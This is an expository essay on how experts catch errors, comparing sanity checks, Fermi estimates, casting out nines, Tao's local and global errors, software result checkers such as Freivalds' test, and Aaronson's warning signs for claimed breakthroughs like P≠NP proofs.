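# Sanity checks and overall judgment: how experts detect errors without checking every step

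## Checking the answer and checking the steps

People can check a piece of reasoning, such as a calculation, a proof or a bridge design, in two ways. They can test each step, or they can compare the final answer with what they know from elsewhere, without examining the steps. Teachers, engineers, auditors and journal referees do both, often without separating them, and the two methods do not find all the same mistakes.

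In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya complained of students who calculate that a boat is 16,130 feet long and that its captain, whom they know to be a grandfather, is 8 years and 2 months old, and who are not troubled by either answer. He blamed indifference toward artificial problems more than stupidity. The boat would be three miles long, roughly ten times the length of the largest ships ever built. A teacher can reject that answer without seeing the students' working, but can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong, because a misplaced decimal point, a wrong formula or a misread question could each have produced the same number.

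A *stepwise check* means testing whether each step follows from what came before. A *top-level check* means testing the finished answer against knowledge from outside the work, without rereading the steps. A *sanity check* is a quick top-level check of only whether the answer could be right. Teaching notes on problem solving from Reed College list "Sanity check!" as the first thing to do when looking back at a solution, which means trying some examples and easy properties and seeing whether any example contradicts the result.

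One common tool for this is the *Fermi estimate*, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It is a rough calculation from a few guessed factors and should be right to within about a factor of ten. For example, guessing that a ship is as long as twenty shipping containers of forty feet each gives a length of about 800 feet. The largest ships are longer than that, but 16,130 feet is twenty times the estimate, and Fermi estimates are rarely that far off. Experts also reject answers without calculating anything, by using a *gestalt judgment*, which is an impression of the whole that follows no stated rule. They often cannot say what is wrong.

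Any of these checks can produce a *miss*, by letting a wrong answer through, or a *false alarm*, by rejecting a correct one. Late in 2024, news outlets around the world warned of flame retardants in black plastic cooking utensils. *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), an item from USAf, the association of South Africa's public universities, reports that a mathematical error in the underlying research had put a key chemical above the safe limit when the true figure was ten times below it. People probably missed the error because very few have any idea how much flame retardant is too much, whereas most have some idea how long a boat is.

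False alarms leave fewer traces than missed errors, because the work survives and people forget the objection. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, most of them with journal editors, and about 100 technical referee reports. It quotes a referee who had objected to a proof and wrote in the next round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" On a second look, the result seemed straightforward to verify. Both kinds of failure matter when comparing checks. A checker who rejects everything misses no errors, so the number of errors a checker catches means little without the number of correct answers the same checker rejects.

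### Local errors and global objections

Proofs are a good place to study the difference because a reader can, in principle, check every step. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a blog article called *On "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers, and how to detect them*, which appears in Nagoya University's *Links to Tao's blog articles* (2018). A *local error* here is a step, or small group of steps, that does not hold, such as a division by a quantity that may be zero or an inequality that points the wrong way. A *global objection* is a demonstration that the work, if right, would imply something that people know or strongly believe to be false.

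Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. If a two-hundred-page proof never used the condition "greater than 2", it would also prove that there are no solutions for n = 2, which is false because 3² + 4² = 5². A reader could therefore tell that the proof is wrong by looking only for the places where it uses the condition.

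Tao regards global objections as quicker to find than local errors, and the example shows why. The reader needs only the conclusion and the general method, which he can try on a case he already understands, so the length of the proof hardly matters. Because true premises and valid steps never lead to a false conclusion, the clash with 3² + 4² = 5² guarantees a local error somewhere in the two hundred pages, but it doesn't show where.

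A global objection is also harder to answer. If an inequality on page 40 fails, the author may find a weaker one that is still strong enough for the proof. Fixing lines one at a time does not answer the n = 2 objection, because the objection applies to every version of the proof that does not use the condition. The author needs a new idea and does not know where in the proof it should go.

The objector can also be mistaken. The argument may not carry over to the bad case, because it may rely on the condition without stating it, by citing a theorem that holds only for n greater than 2. And if people believe the unwelcome consequence is false but haven't proved it, their belief may be wrong.

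Checking a proof step by step can miss errors, even local ones. Tao points out two kinds that no single step contains. One is circularity, as when the proof of Lemma 5 uses Lemma 12 and, eight pages later, the proof of Lemma 12 uses Lemma 5. A reader who checks the lemmas one at a time, accepting whatever the author cites, will find that every step follows. The reader can see the circularity only by tracing which lemmas depend on which.

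The other is a term that the author uses in two senses, such as "bounded". Each of the constant functions f₁ = 1, f₂ = 2, f₃ = 3 and so on is bounded, because its values stay below some limit, but the sequence as a whole is not, because no single limit works for all of them. An author may prove on page 10 that "the functions are bounded", meaning that each has its own limit, and on page 30 apply a theorem about bounded functions that requires a common one. The proof on page 10 and the theorem on page 30 are both correct, so to find the error a reader has to compare the two pages and notice that the meaning of "bounded" has changed.

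### The result and the argument

A proof that fails the n = 2 test may still reach a true conclusion. Fermat's Last Theorem is true even though the imaginary proof of it is flawed. Whether an answer is right is a separate question from whether the reasoning is right, and Pólya's one-page list for problem solvers asks both. The list has four phases. The third, carrying out the plan, includes "Check each step." The fourth, looking back, opens with "Can you check the result? Can you check the argument?" A student who reaches those questions has already been through the steps once. Pólya wanted the further checks because errors are always possible, especially in a long and involved argument.

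His main example is the diagonal of a rectangular box with edges a, b and c, for which the class has derived the formula √(a² + b² + c²). The teacher has the students check the formula by asking questions about it, without going back to the derivation. Does it contain all three edges? Does it stay the same when a, b and c are swapped, as it should, since length, width and height play the same role in the problem? If the height c shrinks to zero, does it become the formula for the diagonal of a flat rectangle? Does the diagonal grow when c grows? If all three edges become twelve times as long, does the diagonal also become twelve times as long?

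A "No" to any of these questions would show a serious flaw, but a formula can get a "Yes" to all of them and still be wrong. The formula a + b + c passes every test except the flat rectangle, where it gives a + b instead of √(a² + b²). The formula √(a² + b² + c² + (abc)^(2/3)) passes them all, but for a cube with edges of length 1 it gives 2, while the true diagonal is √3, about 1.73. Nobody is likely to arrive at that formula by accident, so it is reasonable to trust the tests in practice. They catch the mistakes that people tend to make, but only when those mistakes affect the symmetry, the scaling or the special cases.

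Pólya thought the tests do more than catch slips. The student already believed the formula because he derived it carefully. After the tests he believes it more, and the extra confidence "comes from a different source", a sort of experimental evidence. Pólya's advice on checking the argument also aims for an *independent check*, one that does not share the mistakes of the work it tests. He thought that going through the steps again in the same way is a poor check, since we are likely to stumble where we stumbled before. A person who must recheck the whole argument should at least change the order or grouping of the steps. Usually it is enough to pick out the "touchy" points and check those, beginning with the weakest. A second derivation by another route is better still.

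Checking the answer and checking the steps can give different results, and in research they often do. One mathematician Greiffenhagen interviewed had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. While reading the galley proofs, he found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. He withdrew the paper, but two years later somebody else proved that the result was correct.

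In his foreword to the Penguin edition of Pólya's book, Ian Stewart recalls that he and a colleague noticed that an equation from astronomy had exactly eight repeating solutions, five stable and three unstable. A well-understood mechanism called Hopf bifurcation produces the same pattern in systems with the symmetry of an equilateral triangle, which the equation had. But repeating solutions in equations of its type do not arise through Hopf bifurcation, so the explanation failed. Stewart still felt sure that the match could not be a coincidence, and the search for the real reason grew into a research programme of several years.

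This distinction is easy to forget. *Errors in Proofs* (2019), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, retracts a claim he had made in several talks, that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems", which is a much milder charge.

Conversely, faultless steps can lead to a false result only if a premise is false. A supervisor told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student who was presenting his result at the blackboard. The supervisor felt that something was wrong: "This cannot be true." The student answered that he had checked all his computations, and he had. The mistake was in someone else's published paper, which he had relied on. Checking his own steps, however carefully, would not have revealed it unless he had also checked that paper.

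### Three forms of overall check

The supervisor's remark and putting c = 0 in the formula for the diagonal are both top-level checks, but they have little else in common. People use the phrase "seeing that it can't be right" for at least three different activities.

One kind of check is an explicit calculation on the result. The checklist in Michigan State University's *problem solving*, a handout for physics students, consists largely of these: checking the units ("always, always, always!"), checking that the order of magnitude is reasonable, varying a quantity such as gravity to see whether the answer moves the right way, and taking a mass to zero or infinity, where the answer is easy. Anyone who doubts such a check can repeat it. They can also work out on paper, without an experiment, which errors it can detect, as with the faulty formulas for the box.

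Another check is a structural test of the whole argument, in which readers look at what the argument uses and what it would prove, without following it line by line. The n = 2 objection is a structural test. So is Pólya's question "Did you use all the data?" when asked of a proof, and he recommended it for finding the points most worth examining. A structural test gives a reason that other people can examine, but finding the right test case takes knowledge of the field, and if readers misjudge what the argument would prove, that can lead them to reject a good proof. Logic determines what a successful objection establishes, but finding out how often experts make successful objections, and how often they make mistaken ones, requires looking at the record of actual proofs and disputes.

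Experts also make gestalt judgments, which are impressions they cannot explain. An editor told Greiffenhagen that he could get no opinions on one paper until somebody at a party explained that the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake yet. An outsider cannot check such a doubt. The only evidence that could support it is a record of how often the people who feel it turn out to be right, and that record has to include the times they doubted sound work. Interviews establish that mathematicians have these impressions and act on them, but they are weak evidence of how often the impressions are right, because a supervisor who was right at the blackboard has a story to tell and one who was wrong probably forgets the incident.

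The border between these forms is not sharp. Referees sometimes feel that the techniques in a paper are too weak for the theorem it claims. If a referee can name a false statement that the same techniques would also prove, the feeling has become a structural test. Until then it is an impression, though it may be an early stage of the same test. The difference still matters for what others should believe, because algebra can justify a check of units but not a feeling. We therefore have to ask separately which errors each form catches and which it misses, and do the same for the stepwise check.

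## Which errors each kind of check can detect

A theatre has sold 4,817 tickets at 35 dollars each, and a clerk calculates the takings as 4,817 × 35 = 168,595 dollars. The calculation is simple enough that we can say exactly which mistakes each check would catch.

To check a clerk's answer of 168,595 for 4,817 × 35, a colleague could round 4,817 up to 5,000 and compare the answer with 5,000 × 35 = 175,000. Or she could use casting out nines, a test of arithmetic that the Persian scholar Avicenna described around 1020. She adds up the digits of each number, then the digits of the total, and so on until one digit is left. This reduces 4,817 to 2, because its digits add up to 20, and 35 to 8. Multiplying 2 by 8 gives 16, which reduces to 7. If the clerk is right, his answer should also reduce to 7, and it does, because its digits add up to 34 and 3 + 4 = 7. The test works because a number and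 the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine, and the remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their product.

Both of these are top-level checks. The colleague could instead redo the multiplication line by line, which is a stepwise check. She could also compare the clerk's figures with the box-office record and his calculation with the question the manager asked. This is also a top-level check, but it does not test the arithmetic.

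Suppose the clerk makes one of five mistakes. He might add a zero to the answer, swap two of its digits or get one digit wrong. He might miscopy the number of tickets as 4,871 and then multiply correctly. Or he might give the correct product when the manager had asked for the takings after refunds.

| Mistake | Clerk's answer | Rough estimate | Casting out nines | Redoing the multiplication | Comparing with source and question |
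|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra zero | 1,685,950 | catches | misses | catches | misses |
| Two digits swapped | 186,595 | usually misses | misses | catches | misses |
| One wrong digit | 168,695 | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| Input miscopied as 4,871 | 170,485 | misses | misses | misses | catches |
| Wrong question | 168,595 | misses | misses | misses | catches |

The colleague can catch the swapped digits with her rough estimate if she remembers that she rounded the number of tickets up. The true answer then has to be below 175,000, so she will reject 186,595. If she forgets, she will usually miss the error, because 186,595 is only 7% above her estimate and looks close enough.

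Casting out nines catches any single wrong digit except a 0 written as a 9 or the reverse. It misses every extra or misplaced zero and every swap of two digits, because these errors don't change the sum of the digits. The test would catch about 89% of wrong answers chosen at random, since one in nine would pass, but that rate doesn't apply to clerks, whose mistakes tend to be swapped digits and misplaced zeros.

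A related test, casting out elevens, alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right. It catches all three arithmetic mistakes in the table, but it misses swaps between digits two places apart. For example, 861,595 would pass this test, though the rough estimate rules it out.

A check's catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors in the work. If this clerk multiplies well but copies badly, redoing his multiplications will find almost none of his errors.

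### The resolution of a Fermi estimate

The estimate of 175,000 was within 4% of the truth because the colleague knew both factors and rounded only one. A Fermi estimate multiplies guesses, so it is much coarser. The smallest error it can reveal depends on how many guesses it uses and how good they are.

Suppose an estimate is the product of several guesses, each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that about two-thirds of such guesses fall between half and twice the true value. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the errors of the guesses add up on a log scale. If the guesses are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of guesses. For n guesses it is √n × log 2, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 2 to the power √n, which is about 2.7 for two guesses and 4 for four.

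Suppose also that the checker rejects any answer more than two standard deviations above or below the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this rule rejects about 5% of correct answers. A tenfold slip moves the answer by log 10, which is 3.32 × log 2, or 3.32/√n standard deviations. The checker catches the slip unless the estimate is wrong in the same direction by enough to hide it. The probability of catching it is close to Φ(3.32/√n − 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

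| Guessed factors | Uncertainty of the product (one standard deviation) | Difference that triggers the alarm | Share of tenfold slips the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2 | factor of 4 | 91% |
| 2 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 7.1 | 64% |
| 4 | factor of 4 | factor of 16 | 37% |
| 9 | factor of 8 | factor of 64 | 19% |

With two factors, about a third of tenfold slips go undetected, even though a tenfold slip is larger than the difference that triggers the alarm. This happens because the estimate can be wrong in the same direction as the slip. For example, if the estimate is 1.5 times the true value, a result that is ten times too high is only about 6.7 times the estimate.

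An estimate with four factors is within a factor of ten of the truth about 90% of the time, which is the accuracy people expect of a Fermi estimate. Comparing an answer with such an estimate catches more than 99% of thousandfold slips, such as confusing grams with kilograms, but it misses most tenfold slips and catches only about 7% of answers that are too large by a factor of two.

The checker can catch more errors by lowering the threshold for rejecting an answer. At one standard deviation, the four-factor estimate catches 75% of tenfold slips, but it also rejects 32% of correct answers. Even at two standard deviations, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If one answer in a hundred contains a tenfold slip, then in 10,000 answers the check catches 37 of the 100 bad ones and rejects about 450 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. Such an alarm is weak evidence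 of an error and is better treated as a reason to look at the work.

These figures depend on the assumptions. Real guesses probably produce more extreme errors than a normal distribution does, and people tend to be overconfident in their guesses. The independence assumption matters even more. If the same optimism makes all four guesses too high by a factor of 2, the errors don't cancel and the product is 16 times too high. A factor that the checker knows, such as the number of days in a year, adds no uncertainty, so looking up one of the factors is often the easiest way to improve a Fermi estimate.

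### Long chains of steps

A stepwise check can find an error of any size, including the single wrong digit in 168,695, but the chance of missing an error grows with the number of steps. Suppose that each step of an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong and that a reader overlooks one wrong step in ten. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that the reader misses. The chance of missing at least one error in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for ten steps, about 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand.

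False alarms accumulate too. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will raise at least one objection to 63% of flawless hundred-step arguments. Rechecking those steps takes time and can also go wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors and oversights occur independently from step to step, which is probably not quite true. Readers get tired, and an author who misunderstands a concept will misuse it more than once. But some increase in the chance of missing an error is hard to avoid as the number of steps grows, both in a proof and in an AI pipeline, where several AI calls each do part of a task. With a top-level check, there is only one opportunity to miss the error, however many steps led to the answer.

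Even a reader who never overlooks a bad step will miss some errors, because they are not in any of the steps. For example, a proof that x² ≥ x for every number x might consider two cases. If x is 1 or more, multiplying both sides of x ≥ 1 by x gives x² ≥ x. If x is zero or negative, x² is at least zero and x is at most zero, so again x² ≥ x. Both cases are correct, but the proof leaves out the numbers between 0 and 1, where the claim is false. The square of 0.5, for instance, is 0.25.

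If a proof omits a case, a strict reader could object to the final "therefore, for every x", but only by thinking about which cases are missing. Trying a few values of x finds the gap faster. A calculation that omits a step may not even have a final inference to object to. If a clerk fails to subtract refunds, for example, every line he wrote is still correct.

Valid steps can also lead to a wrong result if they start from a false premise, as happened to the doctoral student who relied on a mistaken paper. Engineers relied on a mistaken computer model in the same way when designing Sleipner A, a Norwegian oil platform whose concrete base sank in 1991. And if somebody has misread the question, a stepwise check can confirm that every step is correct without revealing that the work answers a different question. To find either kind of error, the checker needs information that is not in the working.

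### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

Computer scientists have studied these questions formally because they often test programs whose correct outputs nobody knows. In software testing, an *oracle* is any means of telling whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the problem of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automated oracle, a human has to decide whether the output is correct.

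In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often be confident that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program gives a sine as 1.7, it is wrong, because sines lie between −1 and 1. Testers call such knowledge a *partial oracle*. They can use it to reject some wrong answers but not to confirm that an answer is right.

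A partial oracle can also be a relation between several outputs. The sine of −x is always minus the sine of x, so a tester can run the program on both angles and compare the outputs. If they violate this relation, the program has a fault, but a faulty program can also satisfy it. For example, a program that returned x instead of the sine of x would pass this test every time.

Weyuker's observation leaves open how much a passed test is worth. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made that precise for a certain class of tests, which they introduced in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their idea was to attach to a program a second program, a *checker*, that tests the answer each time the main program produces one. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. The checker receives an input, can run the main program as often as it likes,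 and has to output CORRECT or BUGGY. The user chooses a number k that sets the level of confidence, and the checker has to meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If the program's answer on this input is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 10, the checker has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong answer, and at most the same chance of raising a false alarm on a correct program. If the program gets this input right but others wrong, the definition lets the checker output either verdict. BUGGY therefore means that the program has a fault somewhere, but its answer for this input may still be right.

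A checker can satisfy the definition by running another program that is known to be correct and comparing the answers. Kompella and Adleman call this the trivial checker. It is of little use, since anyone who had a correct program would just use that. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a useful checker to do much less work of its own than any program that solves the problem, so that its share of the work shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow. Such a rule goes back to Blum and Kannan, and *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) points out that a checker faster than every correct solution must be different from every correct solution. The rule keeps checking fast and also prevents the checker from simply repeating the calculation.

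Kompella and Adleman built a checker for programs that raise a number a to a power b and find the remainder on division by m, a calculation that underlies much of cryptography. The checker relies on the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program returns 4 as the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷. The program correctly returns 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, not 3. The checker has found a fault without computing the right answer, which is 5.

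On its own, this test shows only whether the program's answers agree with one another. A program that always returned 1 would pass, since 1 × 1 = 1. The full checker therefore starts with cases whose answers are obvious, such as a¹ = a, and works up to larger exponents. It uses the rule to test the answer in question only after it has good evidence that the program is right on most exponents. For large exponents, checking the answer takes considerably less work than computing it. Doubling the number of digits in the exponent roughly doubles the work of computing the power with the best method Kompella and Adleman knew, but adds only a fixed amount to the work of checking it.

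### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the simplest result checker in 1977, before result checkers were defined. It tests the multiplication of square matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. Freivalds' test takes about 3n², or three million.

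Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a random vector r, which is a list of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes little computation, and the checker never works out A × B. If C is correct, the two results always match.

For example, let A have the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), but suppose the program swaps the columns and returns C, with the rows (6, 5) and (8, 7). If r is (1, 1), A(Br) and Cr both equal (11, 15), so the check misses the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) is (5, 7) but Cr is (6, 8), so the checker rejects C. The vector (0, 1) also reveals the error and (0, 0) does not, so a random choice among these four vectors detects it half the time.

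The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has a nonzero entry d in some row and column. Multiplying that row by r gives d times one entry of r, plus a contribution from the other entries. Changing only that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the result by d, so the result can be zero for at most one of the two values. Both values are equally likely, so the test has at least an even chance of revealing the error. After k rounds with fresh random vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

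Because this bound comes from the checker's own coin tosses, it holds for every wrong answer. By contrast, a Fermi estimate's chance of catching an error depends on the error's size, and casting out nines misses swapped digits no matter how often it is repeated. Freivalds' test would also never reveal swapped columns if it used only the vector (1, 1), but choosing r at random avoids this. Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, use random numbers from a normal distribution instead of zeros and ones. They note that, unlike deterministic methods, theirs leaves no pattern of faults completely undetectable. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses random numbers between 0 and 1, which almost always catch a wrong product in a single round.

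The guarantee is a little weaker on a real computer, because rounding means the two sides of the comparison rarely agree exactly. The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance is too small there are false alarms, and if it is too large small errors get through. In *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, Turmon, Granat and colleagues use related checksum methods on matrix and Fourier calculations to detect hardware upsets as well as mistakes in complicated code.

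The checker can also be wrong. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) reports attempts to use formal methods to validate checkers from LEDA, a commercial library for combinatorial and geometric computing. One case study revealed a logical error. The paper describes building result checkers as error-prone work that requires ingenuity and knowledge of the field.

Some problems have no known fast checker. Confirming that 8,051 = 83 × 97 is easy, even though finding the two factors takes some work. Confirming that a delivery route is 480 kilometres long is also easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be about as hard as finding the shortest route.

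### Nearly right answers, and errors at different distances

Sometimes it is enough to know that an answer is nearly right, which can take much less work to check. Ergün and colleagues show how to test whether a long list is nearly in order by looking at only a few of its entries. For this problem, each of the two obvious tests misses errors that the other catches.

An obvious way to test whether a list is sorted is to pick random pairs of neighbours and check that the smaller number comes first. A list that runs from 51 to 100 and then from 1 to 50 is badly out of order, since at least half of the numbers have to move. But only one of its 99 pairs of neighbours is in the wrong order (100 followed by 1), so a check of ten random pairs will miss the error about 90% of the time.

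The other obvious test compares entries at random distances. It would catch that list quickly, because about half of all pairs are in the wrong order. But it usually misses the errors in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on up to 100. Half of the numbers again have to move to sort this list, but only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs are in the wrong order.

Their solution is to pick an entry at random and look it up by *binary search*. The checker compares the entry with the one in the middle of the list, decides which half it should be in, compares it with the middle of that half, and so on. This tests the entry against others both far away and close by. Ergün and colleagues prove that the entries found this way are always in the right order relative to one another. In either of the two bad lists, at least half of the entries therefore fail, so ten random look-ups miss the disorder less than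 once in a thousand tries. For a million entries, each look-up takes about twenty comparisons.

Someone who checks each line of a proof against the one before it can miss when a word like "bounded" changes meaning between distant pages. Comparing only distant parts will miss many small slips.

### When a second check shares the first one's mistakes

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if the errors that escape one are no harder for the other to catch than errors in general. Of 1,000 wrong answers, the first check lets 100 through, and the second catches 90 of those. But suppose that 80 of the 100 belong to a class of errors that neither check can detect. If the second check catches 90% of the other 20, it catches 18, and 82 wrong answers get through both. The benefit of adding a check depends on how many of the escaped errors it catches, and its overall catch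 rate may be a poor guide to that.

Repeating the same check is the extreme case. Running a program twice on the same input can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong answer both times. A second clerk who starts from the miscopied 4,871 will also get 170,485, and the agreement can make people more confident in the wrong number.

The theatre table shows how to choose a second check to go with the first. In that example, someone who has carefully redone the multiplication gains nothing from casting out nines, because it catches only a mistake that redoing has already caught. Comparing the work with the source and the question catches only two of the five mistakes, fewer than redoing the multiplication does, but they are the two that redoing misses.

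An estimate can also share a mistake with the work it checks. The clerk could arrive at 1,685,950 by writing an extra zero at the end of the answer, or by miscopying the number of tickets as 48,170 and multiplying correctly. If his colleague makes her estimate by rounding the number of tickets on his worksheet, she will catch an extra zero in the answer. But if the extra zero is in the number of tickets, she will compute 50,000 × 35 = 1,750,000 and conclude that his answer is about right.

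She would do better to start with the theatre's capacity. With 650 seats and eight performances, the theatre cannot have sold more than 5,200 tickets or taken more than 182,000 dollars. That limit rules out 1,685,950, wherever the extra zero came from, and 186,595. It doesn't rule out 170,485, because the theatre could also have sold 4,871 tickets.

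## Why a result can be too good to be true

Some results make experts suspicious because they are better than anyone had reason to expect. Examples include a short proof that appears to settle a problem specialists have failed to solve for decades, and a police line-up in which all ten witnesses pick the same man. People can often state their reasons for such doubts and calculate how much weight those reasons deserve, even when the doubts sound like prejudice.

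In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how a reader can decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some of his signs concern presentation, such as spending many pages on standard material. Three concern the argument itself: it would also prove something stronger and perhaps false, it conflicts with a known impossibility result, or its techniques seem too weak for the problem.

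### Arguments that prove too much

Aaronson's example of an argument that proves too much involves two similar problems, 3SAT and 2SAT. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list under conditions that each give him up to three options, such as "invite Alice, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list meets every condition. In 2SAT, each condition gives him at most two options.

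2SAT is much easier. If a condition is "invite Alice or invite Bob", leaving out Alice forces the host to invite Bob, which may force another decision, and so on. If this chain ends without a contradiction, he can keep those decisions and move on to the remaining guests. If it reaches a contradiction, he tries inviting Alice instead, and if that fails too, no list works. A computer can do this quickly for thousands of guests. In 3SAT, each condition has three options, so leaving out Alice still leaves a choice between the other two. These choices multiply, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every case.

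Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. 3SAT is in NP because it is easy to compare a guest list with the conditions, so proving that no fast method solves 3SAT would prove that P ≠ NP. A fast method for 3SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, which would prove that P = NP. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether P and NP are equal.

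Many attempted proofs that 3SAT has no fast method count the possible solutions. With 30 guests there are 2³⁰ possible lists, about a billion, and each extra guest doubles the number. The argument is that ruling out each list takes at least one step, so no method can be fast. But 2SAT has just as many lists, and the argument never uses the third option, so it would also prove that 2SAT has no fast method, which is false. The mistake is to assume that each step rules out only one list, when the condition "invite Alice or invite Bob" rules out a quarter of them at once.

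In a comment on Aaronson's post, Luca recalled how one author answered this objection. The author said that his lemma did not apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast method. But the objection already relied on that fact. To answer it, he needed to point to a step in his proof that works for three options and fails for two.

Two years later, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson called this probably the most important sanity check for such proofs and said he was fairly sure it had refuted every attempt he had seen. In MIT News' *3 questions*, he explained how he used another easy variant of 3SAT against Vinay Deolalikar's 2010 attempt. These are global objections in Tao's sense.

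Sometimes an argument would prove something that people believe is false but haven't disproved. Aaronson wrote his ten signs after a mathematician withdrew a claimed fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Experts had no firm view on whether a fast method existed, but Aaronson later linked to an argument that this approach, if it worked, would imply P = NP. That was a strong reason to doubt the approach but didn't refute it, because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP.

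### Known limits and weak techniques

A claim can also contradict a theorem about what is possible. Aaronson spent four months proving a lower limit on how many entries a quantum computer has to look up to find two equal ones in a certain kind of list. Once or twice since then, he has been able to reject a paper without reading it because its claim violated the limit.

Some impossibility results rule out methods of proof. Suppose every computer could consult a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. P would equal NP with some boxes but not with others. Many arguments about computers work whichever box we attach. Such an argument cannot prove that P ≠ NP, because it would also prove P ≠ NP for a box with which P = NP. Luca found that typical bad proofs fail both this test and the 2SAT test.

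One of Aaronson's signs that a claimed result is wrong is that its techniques seem too weak for the problem. He calls this sign the slipperiest and the hardest to apply, but says it decides many cases. He compares it to a friend in Boston who blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and then says you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and can't immediately prove him wrong, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown, because you never crossed an ocean.

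His later list makes the question more precise by applying it to weaker results. P ≠ NP implies many easier statements that nobody has been able to prove, for example that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems grows faster than their length. A proof of P ≠ NP should therefore prove those too, and a reader can ask the author how. If the author has no answer, the proof may still be right, but the reader has a specific gap to ask about.

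Another way to test a result that seems too good to be true is to ask where the difficult work happens. Aaronson, in *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, did this with a 2026 claim about Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. In the key step of Shor's algorithm, the quantum computer calculates an enormous number of powers at once. The JVG algorithm would instead calculate them on an ordinary computer and then load them into the quantum one. But the number of powers grows exponentially with the length of the number to be factored, so calculating and loading them would each take exponential time. Aaronson also noticed that the paper had appeared on an obscure preprint site and that reputable science news outlets had ignored it. Those facts might make a reader suspicious, but the exponential time needed to load the powers is enough to reject the claim.

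### How much a warning sign should count

Aaronson warns that a paper can pass all ten of his tests and be wrong. It can also fail one or more and still be correct, particularly among the last five, which include the test for weak techniques. How much a failed test should count depends on how often correct proofs fail it and how likely the proof was to be correct beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning sign appears in 60% of wrong proofs and 5% of right ones. The sign is then twelve times as common in wrong proofs, so seeing it divides the odds that a proof is right by twelve. The table shows the effect on 10,000 long-shot claims, of which 1% are right, and 10,000 ordinary results from a reliable source, of which 90% are right.

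| Share of claims that are right | Right claims with the sign | Wrong claims with the sign | Chance that a claim with the sign is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 of 100 | 5,940 of 9,900 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 450 of 9,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 43% |

Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of wrong papers and 5% of right ones. Among 10,000 long shots, of which 1% are right, rejecting every paper with the sign avoids 5,940 wrong papers and loses five right ones. Among 10,000 ordinary results, of which 90% are right, the same rule avoids 600 wrong papers but loses 450 right ones. To lower a claim's chance of being right from 90% to 1%, the sign would have to be 891 times as common in wrong papers as in right ones. If 60% of wrong papers had it, at most about one right paper in 1,500 could.

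The 2SAT objection leads to a false alarm only when a reader wrongly concludes that a sound argument also applies to 2SAT, which is easy. False alarms are probably much more common when a reader objects that the techniques seem too weak, because that judgment depends on the reader's sense of what the techniques can do.

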